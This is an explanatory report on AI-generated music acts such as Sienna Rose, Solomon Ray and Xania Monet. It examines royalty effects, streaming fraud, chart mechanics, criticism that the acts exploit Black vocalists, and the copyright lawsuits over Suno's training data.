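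A single act has a tiny effect on what other musicians earn. Spotify paid out $11 billion in 2025, according to Moderelli. An act earning £2,000 a week for a year would take about 1/79,000 of that. A musician who made $10,000 a year from Spotify would lose 13 cents, or less than a dollar if the act earned £2,000 a day.

The loss probably isn't spread evenly. Spotify played Sienna Rose to fans of Olivia Dean when it might otherwise have played another soft soul singer. If all of the £2,000 a week came equally from a hundred lesser-known soul singers, each would lose over £1,000 a year. Nobody outside Spotify can work out the real distribution, because that requires knowing what people would have heard instead.

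### The comparison with K-pop

The BBC said launching an act like Sienna Rose costs "practically zero", whereas K-pop labels spend an average of $1 million (£750,000) a year on each member of a group. An act earning £2,000 a week would need more than seven years to earn back one year's spending on one K-pop singer.

K-pop is an extreme comparison, though. Its labels pay for years of training, choreography and expensive videos, and they expect to make money from concerts and merchandise as well as streams. A soul singer who records at home is a closer rival to Sienna Rose. That singer may already own a microphone and pays a distributor about the same as Sienna Rose's operator does, so AI mainly saves the time it takes to write, rehearse and record.

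It also reduces the time lost when an act fails. The operator could drop the red-haired persona within weeks and try another, while a singer can spend a year on an album that nobody plays. But an act without a performer has no concert income, which matters more than streaming income for many musicians.

### AI's share of uploads and listening

One act may have a negligible effect on royalties, but thousands of people can now release music the same way. Deezer's counts are the best public measure of how many AI-generated tracks reach streaming services. The January and April figures below come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the latest come from Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

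| When | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | Deezer |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | Music Business Worldwide |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at the peak | Deezer |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Wendel |

In the first three rows, the number of other tracks works out to a steady 94,000 to 97,000 or so a day, so AI music was adding to the usual supply rather than replacing it. Better detection may also explain some of the growth.

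AI music accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which attributes the low share to its policy of not recommending AI tracks. The share could therefore be higher on Spotify, which recommended Sienna Rose freely, but Spotify hasn't published a figure.

In February 2026, several musicians' organisations argued in an open letter called "Say No To Suno" that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists", according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. If AI tracks together took 3% of a pool and everyone else's royalties fell by the same proportion, the musician on $10,000 a year would lose $300. This is far more than the 13 cents for Sienna Rose alone, but much less than one might expect from the upload figures.

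A gloomier forecast, by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, or up to €4 billion. That money may not all be lost, and AI music would need a much larger share of listening than it has on Deezer to cause losses that large through the royalty pool alone.

### Fake streams

Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. A typical fraudster uploads songs, has bots play them and collects the royalties. Too many plays of one song would attract attention, so fraudsters spread the plays across many songs, which AI can generate for almost nothing.

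In the best-known case, a North Carolina man pleaded guilty in March 2026. *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming* (Chow, 2026) reports that he had generated hundreds of thousands of songs, used bots to stream them billions of times and taken more than $8 million in royalties. Two billion plays spread over 200,000 songs would be only 10,000 each, which is unremarkable for a single song.

Deezer concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI music. The 85% figure doesn't quite show this, because it is a share of streams, not of uploaders. A few people with bots can produce more plays than thousands of hobbyists whose songs hardly anyone hears. Most fake streams on Deezer also go to music that isn't AI-generated. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only about a third of the fake streams.

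Fake plays take money from other musicians only if the service fails to catch them. Deezer and Spotify don't pay for the ones they detect. Excluding the 85% of plays that are fraudulent cuts the $300 loss in the example above to about $45. Sienna Rose's plays seem to have come mostly from real people, so her royalties raise a different issue.

### What other AI-generated acts earn

SoullessMusic, a website that tracks AI-generated acts on Spotify, estimates that the acts in its database earn a total of $5.7 million a year, according to 404 Media. It attributes $1.5 million of that to one act, mikeeysmind. Another site, SlopTracker, displays a running total of the money that AI acts on Spotify's official playlists are "draining" from human musicians. The total rises by $0.1188 a second, or about $3.7 million a year. Calling this a drain assumes that human musicians would otherwise have received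 all of the money.

Kapwing's estimates are much lower. Its highest earner on Spotify, the blues act Enlly Blue, had made $380,800 from 95.2 million streams over its whole career by July 2026. SoullessMusic's leading act supposedly earns nearly four times that in one year. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* reported that Kapwing's top ten together had made about $2.38 million on Spotify.

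The two projects started from different lists of acts, and neither had access to anyone's royalty statements. SoullessMusic's creator, Graeme Fulton, admits that its detection produces false positives, and one popular human musician wrongly included in the database could inflate the total considerably. Kapwing's method is easier to check because it simply multiplies lifetime streams by $0.004. At that rate, Sienna Rose's 20 million streams were worth about $80,000 by the end of January. Kapwing found only 15 acts with six-figure earnings, and Sienna Rose was probably about to join them.

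### Whether listeners chose this

A defender of the operator could reply that no musician is entitled to an audience. Pro-rata royalties depend on what people play, and millions of people played these songs. If they preferred "Into the Blue" to a human singer's ballad, the human singer lost a fair competition to a new rival. Some listeners liked the music. One Bluesky user quoted by the BBC was disappointed to learn about the AI because "the music isn't BAD".

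The argument is weaker for autoplay, where listeners simply didn't skip the song. It also assumes that people knew what they were choosing. Spotify's profile for Sienna Rose didn't mention AI in January, and 404 Media later found no AI disclosure on any of the dozens of tracks it checked. However, Fortune (2026) reported in August that Spotify was introducing credits that let artists declare their use of AI.

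Many people seem not to realise that they have AI music in their libraries. In Deezer's survey of November 2026, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. The two groups were different, and one track in a large library is easy to overlook, but the gap is too large to ignore. In the same survey, 72% of users wanted to know when a service was recommending AI music to them.

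Telling people that the music is AI-generated would probably shrink the audience but not eliminate it. Only 41% of users in the survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. Xania Monet and the country act Breaking Rust reached Billboard charts while openly using AI, so at least some listeners will knowingly choose such music.

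## Solomon Ray and other AI acts on the music charts

In November 2025, two months before Sienna Rose made the news, an AI-generated gospel singer called Solomon Ray reached number one on American sales charts. Its creator, Christopher Jermaine Townsend, a Mississippi rapper who performs as Topher, publicly defended the project against its critics.

Townsend is a conservative activist and former cryptologic analyst in the US Air Force. Axios' *Synthetic soul* reports that he used AI tools for Solomon Ray's voice, persona, lyrics and production. Christianity Today's *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025) adds that he performed at a rally that coincided with the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Townsend, who is Black, told Axios that Solomon Ray was "a musical project, not a political puppet".

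### Solomon Ray's rise on the sales charts

Christianity Today reported on 21 November that Solomon Ray had topped the Christian and gospel albums chart that week on iTunes, Apple's download store. According to Relevant's *The Top Christian Artist on iTunes Is AI*, the leading release was the EP *Faithful Soul*, and the act also had the store's top two Christian songs, with "Find Your Rest" first.

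Complex's *AI Gospel Artist Solomon Ray Sparks Controversy as Songs Reach No. 1* listed Solomon Ray's "Find Your Rest" first and "Goodbye Temptation" fifth on Billboard's Gospel Digital Song Sales chart. Primetimer's *Who is Christopher Jermaine Townsend?* later listed them in the top two places. But his album had already dropped to No. 15 on the iTunes chart by the time American Songwriter checked. iTunes updates its rankings throughout the day, so an album can rise quickly after a burst of purchases and fall just as fast.

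The act's well-documented first places are all for paid downloads, but some reports made its success sound broader. American Songwriter called iTunes a streaming service, and Axios wrote that the act had "broken through a major streaming chart". Axios also listed a first place among Christian songs on Apple Music, which is a streaming service, but may have confused it with iTunes, since Apple runs both.

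Solomon Ray had over 324,000 monthly listeners on Spotify on 21 November, according to Christianity Today. The Post Millennial's *Christian artists slam AI soul singer after song hits top spot* reports over 500,000, presumably from a later date. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of Sienna Rose's audience in mid-January. No report at that time mentioned Sienna Rose on any sales chart.

Townsend disclosed the use of AI, but not everywhere. 930 AM The Answer's *Forrest Frank Sounds Alarm on AI Christian Music* reports that the act's Instagram page included the words "AI Voice". A video of "Silent Night" on the page had a small "AI info" note, which opened a message saying AI might have been used for anything from retouching a photo to generating entirely new content. A viewer could read these disclosures and still think the singer was real.

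Spotify users got even less help recognising that Solomon Ray was AI-generated. His biography there called him a "Mississippi-made soul singer", and a passage quoted by The Post Millennial said he sang "as if he's testifying from experience". Townsend called himself "the man behind the machine" in an Instagram video on 19 November, after the EP had topped the iTunes chart.

### The dispute among Christian musicians

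The best-known critic was Forrest Frank, whose song "Your Way's Better" had topped Billboard's Hot Christian Songs chart earlier that year. Frank said AI "does not have the Holy Spirit inside of it," so it was strange for listeners to open their spirits to it. He had just released a Christmas single, so he was also competing with Solomon Ray for sales.

Townsend replied in the 19 November video that the music was "definitely inspired by a Christian", and that he didn't see why it mattered whether a Christian performed it. He said God could use any vehicle to reach people, including AI, and accused Frank of gatekeeping.

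Frank's argument that AI doesn't contain the Holy Spirit also applies to the synthesizers that churches already use. Chris Hope, a minister who runs a church consulting firm in Boston, told Axios that AI was an extension of the electronics in church music. Insights' *An AI Named Solomon Ray Now Tops Christian Charts* reports that Townsend's supporters also compare AI to synthesizers and autotune.

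But Hope also raised an objection that doesn't apply to a synthesizer. Black gospel music is rooted in testimony, in which real people tell what God has done in their lives. "If you've never been born, how can you be born again?" he asked. Axios, Christianity Today and 930 AM The Answer all report that AI also produced the lyrics, which makes it hard for Townsend to argue that the testimony is his own and the software only sings it.

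Listeners were divided as well. One viewer of the "Silent Night" video found the lyrics beautiful but said it felt wrong to hear them from "a thing without a soul". Another listener, quoted in Country Music Family's *Forrest Frank Speaks Out Against Chart-Topping A.I. Christian "Artist"*, cited Psalm 150, which calls on everything that has breath to praise the Lord. Townsend told Axios he had received thousands of messages from people who felt comforted by the songs, though nobody else can check this.

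Christianity Today traces the disagreement to two ideas of what Christian music is for. Townsend suggests that a song is mainly a way to convey the gospel, in which case it matters little who sings it. Frank believes a song is meant to bring the listener into contact with God, so the singer's faith may be essential. The argument is older than AI, since the Church of Christ has historically objected even to musical instruments in worship.

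The act also caused trouble for a real musician named Solomon Ray, who leads worship at Fresh Life Church in Kalispell, Montana. Friends began texting him about his sudden success, some as a joke and others because they thought the songs were his. He had recently released an album and a Christmas single, so the shared name could have confused people looking for his music.

Ray told Christianity Today that he recognised the AI at once from "something in the high end of the vocals" and from how precise everything was. He also argued that "God wants costly worship" and that someone who generates a song with AI puts none of their heart into it. That is probably too strong, since a creator may spend hours choosing between versions, but AI removes most of the work of writing and performing.

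The dispute continued after Solomon Ray left the top of the charts. In September 2026, The Christian Post's *Natalie Grant warns Church on use of AI to shape spirituality* (2026) reported a new warning about AI in Christian music from Grant, a singer with nine Grammy nominations.

### How few downloads can top a sales chart

Billboard's Digital Song Sales charts rank songs by their weekly paid downloads from shops such as iTunes and Amazon. Genres such as gospel and country have separate charts. Streams don't count, even though most people now listen by streaming.

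Downloads were already falling in 2021, when sales of country tracks dropped 14.6% to 23.8 million, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2022). The number of sales needed to lead the country chart has also dropped since then. The figures below come from Radio X, a radio station's website, Billboard's *Country Update* (2025), Newswav's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now* and Neon Music.

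| When | No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales | Downloads in the week | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Walker Hayes, "Fancy Like" | 10,300 | Radio X |
| October 2023 | Toby Keith, "Don't Let the Old Man In" | 13,000 | Radio X |
| August 2025 | Morgan Wallen, "Miami" | 4,000 | Billboard |
| October 2025 | Song not named | 3,000 | Newswav |
| November 2025 | Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | about 2,500 | Neon Music |

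These weeks show that a few thousand sales were enough in 2025. At $0.99 each, 2,500 copies of "Walk My Walk" cost less than $2,500. The weeks aren't a representative sample, though, because a television performance, for instance, boosted Keith's song.

Billboard counts a sale only if the buyer makes a reasonably substantial payment, according to Michigan Public, so a label can't sell thousands of songs for a penny each and have them count. But a small group of fans paying the normal price can still have a large effect on the charts. Nobody has published sales figures for "Find Your Rest", but gospel is a smaller market than country, so the song may have needed fewer sales to chart than a country song would.

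Radio charts are harder for an unknown act to enter, because someone at a station has to choose the song. Billboard's Country Airplay chart ranks songs by audience impressions across 145 monitored stations, counting one impression for each listener per play. In Billboard's *Country Update* (2025) of 5 December, the leading song had 27.2 million impressions from 6,880 plays, or nearly 4,000 listeners per play. The song in 60th place had about 908,000 impressions.

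Music charts rank songs by different measures. Adult R&B Airplay, on which Xania Monet appeared, counts plays on a panel of stations, according to RTTNews' *Victoria Monet's 'Let Me' Reaches No. 1*. Hot Christian Songs combines several kinds of data, including streams and downloads since 2013, Michigan Public reports. Spotify's Viral 50 favoured recent growth over total plays.

### The Velvet Sundown

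The Velvet Sundown was the first of these acts to become widely known. In the summer of 2025, its 1970s-style rock gained a million monthly listeners on Spotify before the band described itself as a "synthetic music project", according to DW. Sienna Rose also became popular without such a disclosure, but her operator has never admitted using AI.

The number made headlines, but Breaking Rust, Cain Walker and Xania Monet soon "sizably eclipsed" it, according to Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025). A Billboard reporter interviewed in Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* considered Xania Monet's record deal that September a bigger turning point for the industry.

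### Xania Monet

According to The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*, Telisha Jones writes the lyrics for Xania Monet and uses Suno to generate the vocals. Jones's manager, Romel Murphy, says about 90% of the lyrics draw on personal experience. Most of the stories in the songs therefore come from a real person's life, so Jones can answer the objection about testimony better than Townsend can.

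The $3 million in that headline may not be the price of the deal. *Meet Xania Monet, the AI artist that just signed a record deal* (Taylor, 2025) cites Billboard's report that bidding reached $3 million before Hallwood Media closed a "multimillion-dollar" deal, but no exact figure is public. According to The Decoder, subsidiaries of the major record companies held back from bidding because their parent companies were suing Suno.

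Hallwood was betting on future growth, whatever the exact price. The Urban News' *Xania Monet* cites a Billboard estimate that the songs had earned a little over $52,000 from 17 million American streams. At that rate, they would need roughly 980 million streams to earn $3 million.

Xania Monet has the most varied chart record of these acts. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped the R&B download chart and reached No. 20 on Hot R&B Songs, which combines streams, sales and radio play. In autumn 2025 it entered Adult R&B Airplay at No. 30. RNZ's *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut* reported that no AI-powered artist had appeared on a Billboard airplay chart before.

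That was an advance because radio staff had to choose the song, but only 15 reporting stations had played it, according to AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History*.

### Breaking Rust

"Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated country act Breaking Rust, topped Country Digital Song Sales in November 2025. Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025) called it the most-downloaded country song in America and said AI was pushing humans down the charts. The song was the most downloaded that week, but it needed only about 2,500 buyers to get there. Morgan Wallen's "I Got Better" was first on Hot Country Songs, the broader chart.

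Synnistry's *AI Artists Are Taking Over the Charts* names the songwriter Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the person behind Breaking Rust. Hypebeast's *Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk," an AI-Generated Song* (2025) describes the vocals as "AI-tagged" and notes that no human singer is credited. Some fans evidently didn't know this, since Newswav found comments begging Breaking Rust to tour in Australia and London.

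Lee Thomas Miller, board president of the Nashville Songwriters Association International, called the result "fishy" and doubted that thousands of people had really bought the song, Neon Music reported. But the sales could be explained without fraud. The song had about three million Spotify streams around that time, according to Christianity Today, or one purchase in the winning week for every 1,200 streams. It was also on Spotify's Viral 50 for the United States, so it could plausibly have found paying fans, though none of this shows who bought the copies.

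Nashville's songwriters already used Suno. Billboard's December newsletter describes an informal rule that AI was acceptable for demos, the rough recordings writers make to interest a singer, but not for music sold to the public. Breaking Rust violated that rule by selling AI music to the public. Even AI demos can take work from musicians, because playing on demos is a traditional way to start a studio career.

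### Enlly Blue, Eddie Dalton and IngaRose

Enlly Blue, a blues act created by the Vietnamese songwriter Thong Viet, shows that a chart position can be a poor measure of an act's audience. Soap Central's *Solomon Ray to Xania Monet, a list of AI artists* puts it at No. 44 on Billboard's Emerging Artists chart of 18 October 2025, with 5.3 million streams. That chart ranks developing acts by sales, streams and radio play. By July 2026, Enlly Blue had 95.2 million Spotify streams, which put it first in Kapwing's earnings list. The two counts may not cover the same countries, but the act clearly kept growing without a famous No. 1.

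"Another Day Old" by Eddie Dalton, an AI-generated blues singer, spent nearly a week at No. 1 on iTunes in spring 2026, and two more of the act's songs were in the top ten, according to The Washington Times (2026). ARY News' *Eddie Dalton* reported that three songs in the top ten had together sold about 6,900 copies in a week and had 525,000 streams.

In Britain, "Another Day Old" reached No. 2 on the Official Singles Sales Chart, which counts downloads, CDs and vinyl but not streams. Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* found that the song was missing from the main Top 100 that same week. It wasn't among the 200 most-streamed songs on Spotify in the UK either. Showbiz411's *Pop Charts* (2026) raised the possibility that someone was conning iTunes, but a song with a modest following could also sell a few thousand copies.

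In April 2026 another AI-generated act, the R&B singer IngaRose, topped the American and global iTunes charts with "Celebrate Me". People had used the song in more than 300,000 TikTok videos, which helps explain its sales.

Reporters have linked both Eddie Dalton and IngaRose to Dallas Little, a producer in South Carolina. Soap Central reports that Little is also behind Cain Walker, an AI-generated act that reached No. 3 on the country download chart while Breaking Rust was No. 1. If those reports are right, one producer has had hits with three invented singers in different genres. This makes it more plausible that Sienna Rose's operator also runs other acts, though it doesn't help identify them.

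### How Sienna Rose compares

| Act | Known creator | Open about AI | Human-written lyrics | Where it charted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sienna Rose | No | Not in January 2026 | Unknown | Viral chart |
| Solomon Ray | Christopher Jermaine Townsend | On social media | No | Paid downloads |
| The Velvet Sundown | No | Only once it was popular | Unknown | Best known for its listener count |
| Xania Monet | Telisha Jones | Yes | Yes | Downloads, radio and combined charts |
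| Breaking Rust | Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor | Yes, but some fans missed it | No, according to Axios | Downloads, viral and combined charts |
| Enlly Blue | Thong Viet | Unclear | Unclear | Combined chart |

Sienna Rose differs from Solomon Ray mainly in having no known creator and no disclosure of AI. On Spotify, the difference in disclosure was smaller than it appears in the table, because both biographies described the singer as a real person. Outside Spotify, a curious listener could find the "AI Voice" description on Solomon Ray's Instagram page and, from 19 November, a video of Townsend explaining himself. For Sienna Rose, a listener in January could find only the disputed @siennarosely accounts, which insisted that she was real.

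The charts also measured different kinds of success. Solomon Ray came first on charts based only on purchases of individual songs or albums. Sienna Rose had three songs in a viral chart, but no report puts any of them at No. 1. Sienna Rose's much larger audience could hear the songs at no extra cost.

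## The criticism that AI soul singers exploit Black women vocalists

The pictures of Sienna Rose, Xania Monet and Solomon Ray all show Black singers, and their songs belong to genres that Black Americans created. Many critics therefore object to these acts more strongly than they would to an invented rock band.

In *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?*, published in the online newspaper The Nerve, the poet and critic Kadish Morris (2026) found it "very telling" that the persona had started as a white redhead. Morris wrote that soul and R&B came from African American communities facing oppression in the 1940s and 1950s, and that it was "maddening" to see the genres become "mere code". For *Black Canadian Artists Are Being Displaced By AI*, Dada (2026) interviewed the singer Lala Noel, who has won two Juno awards. Noel called such acts "a modern day minstrel scene" and compared them to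 "white people trying to interpret what they believe a Black person would say".

Caroline Kwan called the act "deeply insidious" in a post on X on 13 January, which appears in Music Musings and Such's *Plastic Roses*. Kwan also called it a "stolen" patchwork of genres that D'Angelo, a leading neo-soul singer who had died three months before, had revolutionised.

These critics make four claims: that the operator used a Black woman's face because it sold, that the software learned from Black singers without permission or payment, that the act takes listeners and money from living Black women, and that it copies a genre that grew out of Black experience without sharing that experience. For Sienna Rose, the evidence is strongest that the operator changed the act's face, and fairly good that the software was trained on unlicensed music. Nobody has measured any lost income. Whether copying the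 style is wrong is mostly a moral question that facts about the act can only partly answer.

### Digital blackface and older cases

In nineteenth-century American minstrel shows, white performers blackened their faces and sang and joked as caricatures of Black people. Digital blackface is the online version, in which people who aren't Black use Black voices, faces or mannerisms, often for profit. The writer Kemi-Olivia Alemoru, quoted in a student project at the University of Edinburgh, defines it as benefiting from "a proximity to Blackness in the digital age".

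AI has made this much easier. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* (2026) summarises an investigation that found more than 100 social media accounts, run from 34 countries, with sexual images of AI-generated Black women. Hill's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two platforms began acting against AI influencers that seemed to use Black women's content without consent. Hill's *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (2026) covers a dispute in November over Emma, a Nuance Labs avatar with the looks and mannerisms of a Black woman.

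Some of these figures copy one particular woman. TheGrio's *SZA's music has been used to train AI without her consent* (2026) describes how Tatiana Elizabeth, a Black influencer, discovered that a white influencer had used AI to put her own head on Elizabeth's content. The white influencer apologised. Sienna Rose's portraits are not known to copy a real woman. But some TikTok users thought the @siennarosely videos used another woman's footage, and if they were right, whoever made the videos wronged that woman in a similar way.

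Black women's work in music made other people famous long before AI singers existed. In *Who Owns The Beat?*, Little (2025) gives the example of "Hound Dog", which many people know only as an Elvis Presley hit. The Black blues singer Big Mama Thornton recorded it in 1952, four years before Presley. Little calls her the song's creator, which isn't quite right, because two white songwriters, Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, wrote it for her.

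Thornton's name was at least on her record. Martha Wash got no credit for her vocals on C+C Music Factory's 1990 hit "Gonna Make You Sweat", and another woman mimed to them in the video. Wash sued. A singer in her position could prove that the voice was hers, but an AI song generator is trained on so many recordings that no single vocalist can easily prove that the voice in a generated song is hers.

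### Why the face changed

Morris says the operator switched to a Black woman because the white one wasn't getting enough attention. In Album Blitz's slightly different account, the white redhead and the brunette disappeared from most streaming services after the R&B songs had succeeded. Either account supports the charge that the operator treated a Black woman's appearance as a commercial option.

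Neither shows that the face caused the success, because the music also changed, from the redhead's acoustic guitar to the Black woman's soul songs. Someone who heard "Into the Blue" after an Olivia Dean playlist may not have seen a picture. Separating the two effects would require releasing the same songs under a white singer's picture, and no report describes such a release.

The genre didn't require a Black face, however. White singers such as Amy Winehouse and Adele have sold millions of soul records, so the operator could have kept the redhead and changed only the music. The operator has never explained the choice, but presumably thought a Black singer would be more convincing. That reasoning is close to what Morris objects to.

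The headline of Morris's article also raises the question of whether Sienna Rose is "really Black". A generated woman has no race, so the question matters only for the operator, whose race is unknown. The white persona doesn't help answer it, because a Black producer might also have started with a white singer, especially if they expected one to be easier to sell. If the operator is Black, the term "digital blackface" no longer fits in its usual sense, though the complaints about training and income would still apply.

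Noel told Dada that many popular AI songs and Black "artists" "do not have Black people behind them". This may well be true, but nobody has published a count. Dada offers Haven's "I Run" as proof, but one disputed song can't establish a general pattern. Some AI artists do have Black people behind them. Christopher Townsend, who is Black, created the soul and gospel act Solomon Ray, and the Black producer Timbaland is developing an AI artist called TaTa.

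### FN Meka

The best-known precedent is FN Meka, a virtual rapper that looked like a Black cyborg and had more than ten million followers on TikTok. Capitol Records announced on 14 August 2022 that it had signed the act. It dropped FN Meka nine days later.

Fortune (2022) reported that social media users had called FN Meka digital blackface and said its posts trivialised prison and police brutality. One post showed a police officer beating the rapper in a cell for refusing to "snitch". In an open letter to Capitol, the activist group Industry Blackout described the character as "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes", with slurs in its lyrics and mannerisms taken from Black artists. Capitol apologised and admitted it had not asked enough questions about equity or how the project worked.

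FN Meka's founders were Brandon Le, who is Asian, and Anthony Martini, who is white. Martini answered that the voice belonged to a Black man and that the team was very diverse. When reporters asked to speak to the Black people involved, Martini said they preferred to stay anonymous. Kyle the Hooligan, a Black rapper from Houston, then said he had been the original voice and that Le's company had broken its promises and stopped contacting him once the character became popular. Martini left the project and conceded that it had used less AI than he had claimed.

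So a Black contributor doesn't necessarily make such a project fair, because the company may still treat that person badly. The reply that Sienna Rose's operator might be Black doesn't necessarily answer the criticism either, because it would still matter whether the operator had paid anyone else for singing, writing or posing, and on what terms.

The complaint about stereotypes is much weaker for Sienna Rose. Its songs are gentle, rather vague love songs, with nothing like FN Meka's beating in the cell. The campaign against FN Meka could also put pressure on a large company, Capitol. The labels linked to Sienna Rose, Broke and Nostalgic Records, are far less exposed, and neither has explained who is behind the act. The criticism doesn't seem to have stopped people listening. "Into the Blue" had more than 12 million plays when Morris wrote on 6 March, up from five million in mid-January.

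### What the software learned from

In June 2026 The Atlantic released a tool for searching four collections of music that AI developers share. *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* (Reisner, 2026) reports that the largest has 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. The R&B singer SZA searched for her name and wrote that AI had "trained off 238 of my songs". Paste's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used* also quotes her as writing "I AINT HEARD A WHITE AI SONG YET" and calling Black artists "the easiest to steal from".

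Sienna Rose's earliest releases had a white woman on the cover, so the remark about white AI songs is wrong if taken literally. SZA's broader point may still hold if operators choose Black personas more often than one would expect, but nobody has counted.

The search result is also weaker evidence than SZA suggests. According to the tool's description, quoted in Mixmag's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used*, a song's presence in a collection doesn't prove that a company trained on it. Some collections hold several copies of the same song, so the 238 may include duplicates. The largest collection contains YouTube links and track descriptions but no audio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. Developers have downloaded each collection several thousand times, but the public doesn't know which companies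 used most of the collections.

Suno's own statements in court are much better evidence. In August 2024 the company said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. On 1 September 2026 it admitted using a downloading program called YT-DLP to take audio from YouTube for training (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*). It also acknowledged using "tens of millions" of recordings. Universal and Sony, which are suing Suno, say the evidence it handed over showed that millions of these were theirs (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*).

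A collection of that size from YouTube almost certainly included many unlicensed recordings of Black women singing soul. Their link to Sienna Rose depends on one company's software, Pex's detector, which attributed five of the songs to Suno. Even if the detector was right, nobody can say how much any one singer contributed to the voice on "Into the Blue". Morris contrasts this with sampling, in which a producer puts part of an old record into a new one and a listener can often trace the source.

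### Lawsuits, licences and consent

US courts have not yet decided whether Suno was allowed to do this. Suno relies on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, depending on factors such as its purpose and effect on the market. It argues that the copying happens out of public view and serves to create new music that doesn't infringe anyone's rights. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV wrote in August that a ruling on fair use would probably settle the main issue in the case.

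GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers, sued Suno in Germany over songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court found that Suno had broken both American and German law by training on the songs without a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The court also found that Suno's model had stored the songs and could produce close copies, according to the law firm CMS. American judges don't have to follow a German court's reading of American law, and Suno can still appeal (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists’ proposed class action against Suno*).

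Meanwhile, several companies have licensed their music. The table shows the licensing status of the largest ones by autumn 2026, based on Music Business Worldwide's article about the four collections and its *Suno launches v6 AI music models*.

| Company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled in October 2025, with a licence |
| Sony | Suing | Suing |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025, with a licence | Settled in November 2025, with a licence |
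| BMG | Licence in August 2026 | No deal reported |
| Believe | Licence in September 2026 | No deal reported |

Suno launched v6, its first models trained with licensed music, on 9 September 2026 and retired its older models the same day. Suno says v6 uses music from its partners and data on which of two versions of a song users prefer, but nothing from Universal or Sony. The two companies dispute this and filed a second suit on 18 September, over 60,202 more recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). They argued that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

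The dispute over v6 does not affect Sienna Rose's known catalogue, which came out between September and December 2025. If the operator used Suno, it was an older model. Some money may still reach singers for that period, because BMG says its deal also settles Suno's earlier use of its music. The financial terms of the settlements with Warner and Universal are secret.

A licence from a record company also doesn't mean the singer consented. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said Warner had worked out which music to hand over, and that the companies decide how to distribute their share of Suno's revenue. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without payment or credit. A soul singer whose label owns her recordings could therefore have them used to train a fully licensed model without her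 agreement.

In early September, Suno circulated an advert in which someone showed Mary J. Blige, one of the most successful R&B singers, how the app could imitate her vocal style, and she seemed to approve. Fans attacked her for it, but Strange (2026) explains in *How Mary J. Blige Got Dragged by Fans* that she had never agreed to promote the company. Suno said it had made a deal with someone who claimed to represent her, and withdrew the advert.

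### Listeners and income

The R&B singer Kehlani criticised Xania Monet's record deal in September 2025, arguing that newcomers were losing their place to "a computer program". Kehlani suggested that Monet's creator, Telisha Jones, could have published her poems as a book, according to TheHub.news. SZA also objected, but at the time mainly to the pollution that AI data centres cause in poor communities.

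An AI-generated act most clearly takes a human singer's place when it gets a record deal, because labels have limited budgets. Christian McCurdy, a talent manager Little interviewed, asked why a company would sign a young Bruno Mars, who needs years of development, when a machine costs a fraction as much. Hallwood's money for Xania Monet might otherwise have gone to a human singer. There is no report of anyone paying Sienna Rose's operator an advance, so the argument is weak in that case.

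Sienna Rose and similar acts could still have taken listening time from living soul singers. One X user quoted by Music Musings and Such had started playing Olivia Dean, and within two days Spotify was recommending Sienna Rose, whose sound was "similar, but more generic". Noel's grandmother became so fond of some AI singers in the style of Aretha Franklin and Donny Hathaway that Noel had to tell her they weren't real. But that listening time might not have gone to a Black woman singing today. The X user might otherwise have heard a man, a white singer or a record from 1972, and Noel's grandmother might have gone back to Franklin.

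One act takes almost nothing from each musician in the royalty pool, so the claim is plausible only if similar singers bore most of the losses. Spotify has published nothing that would show this.

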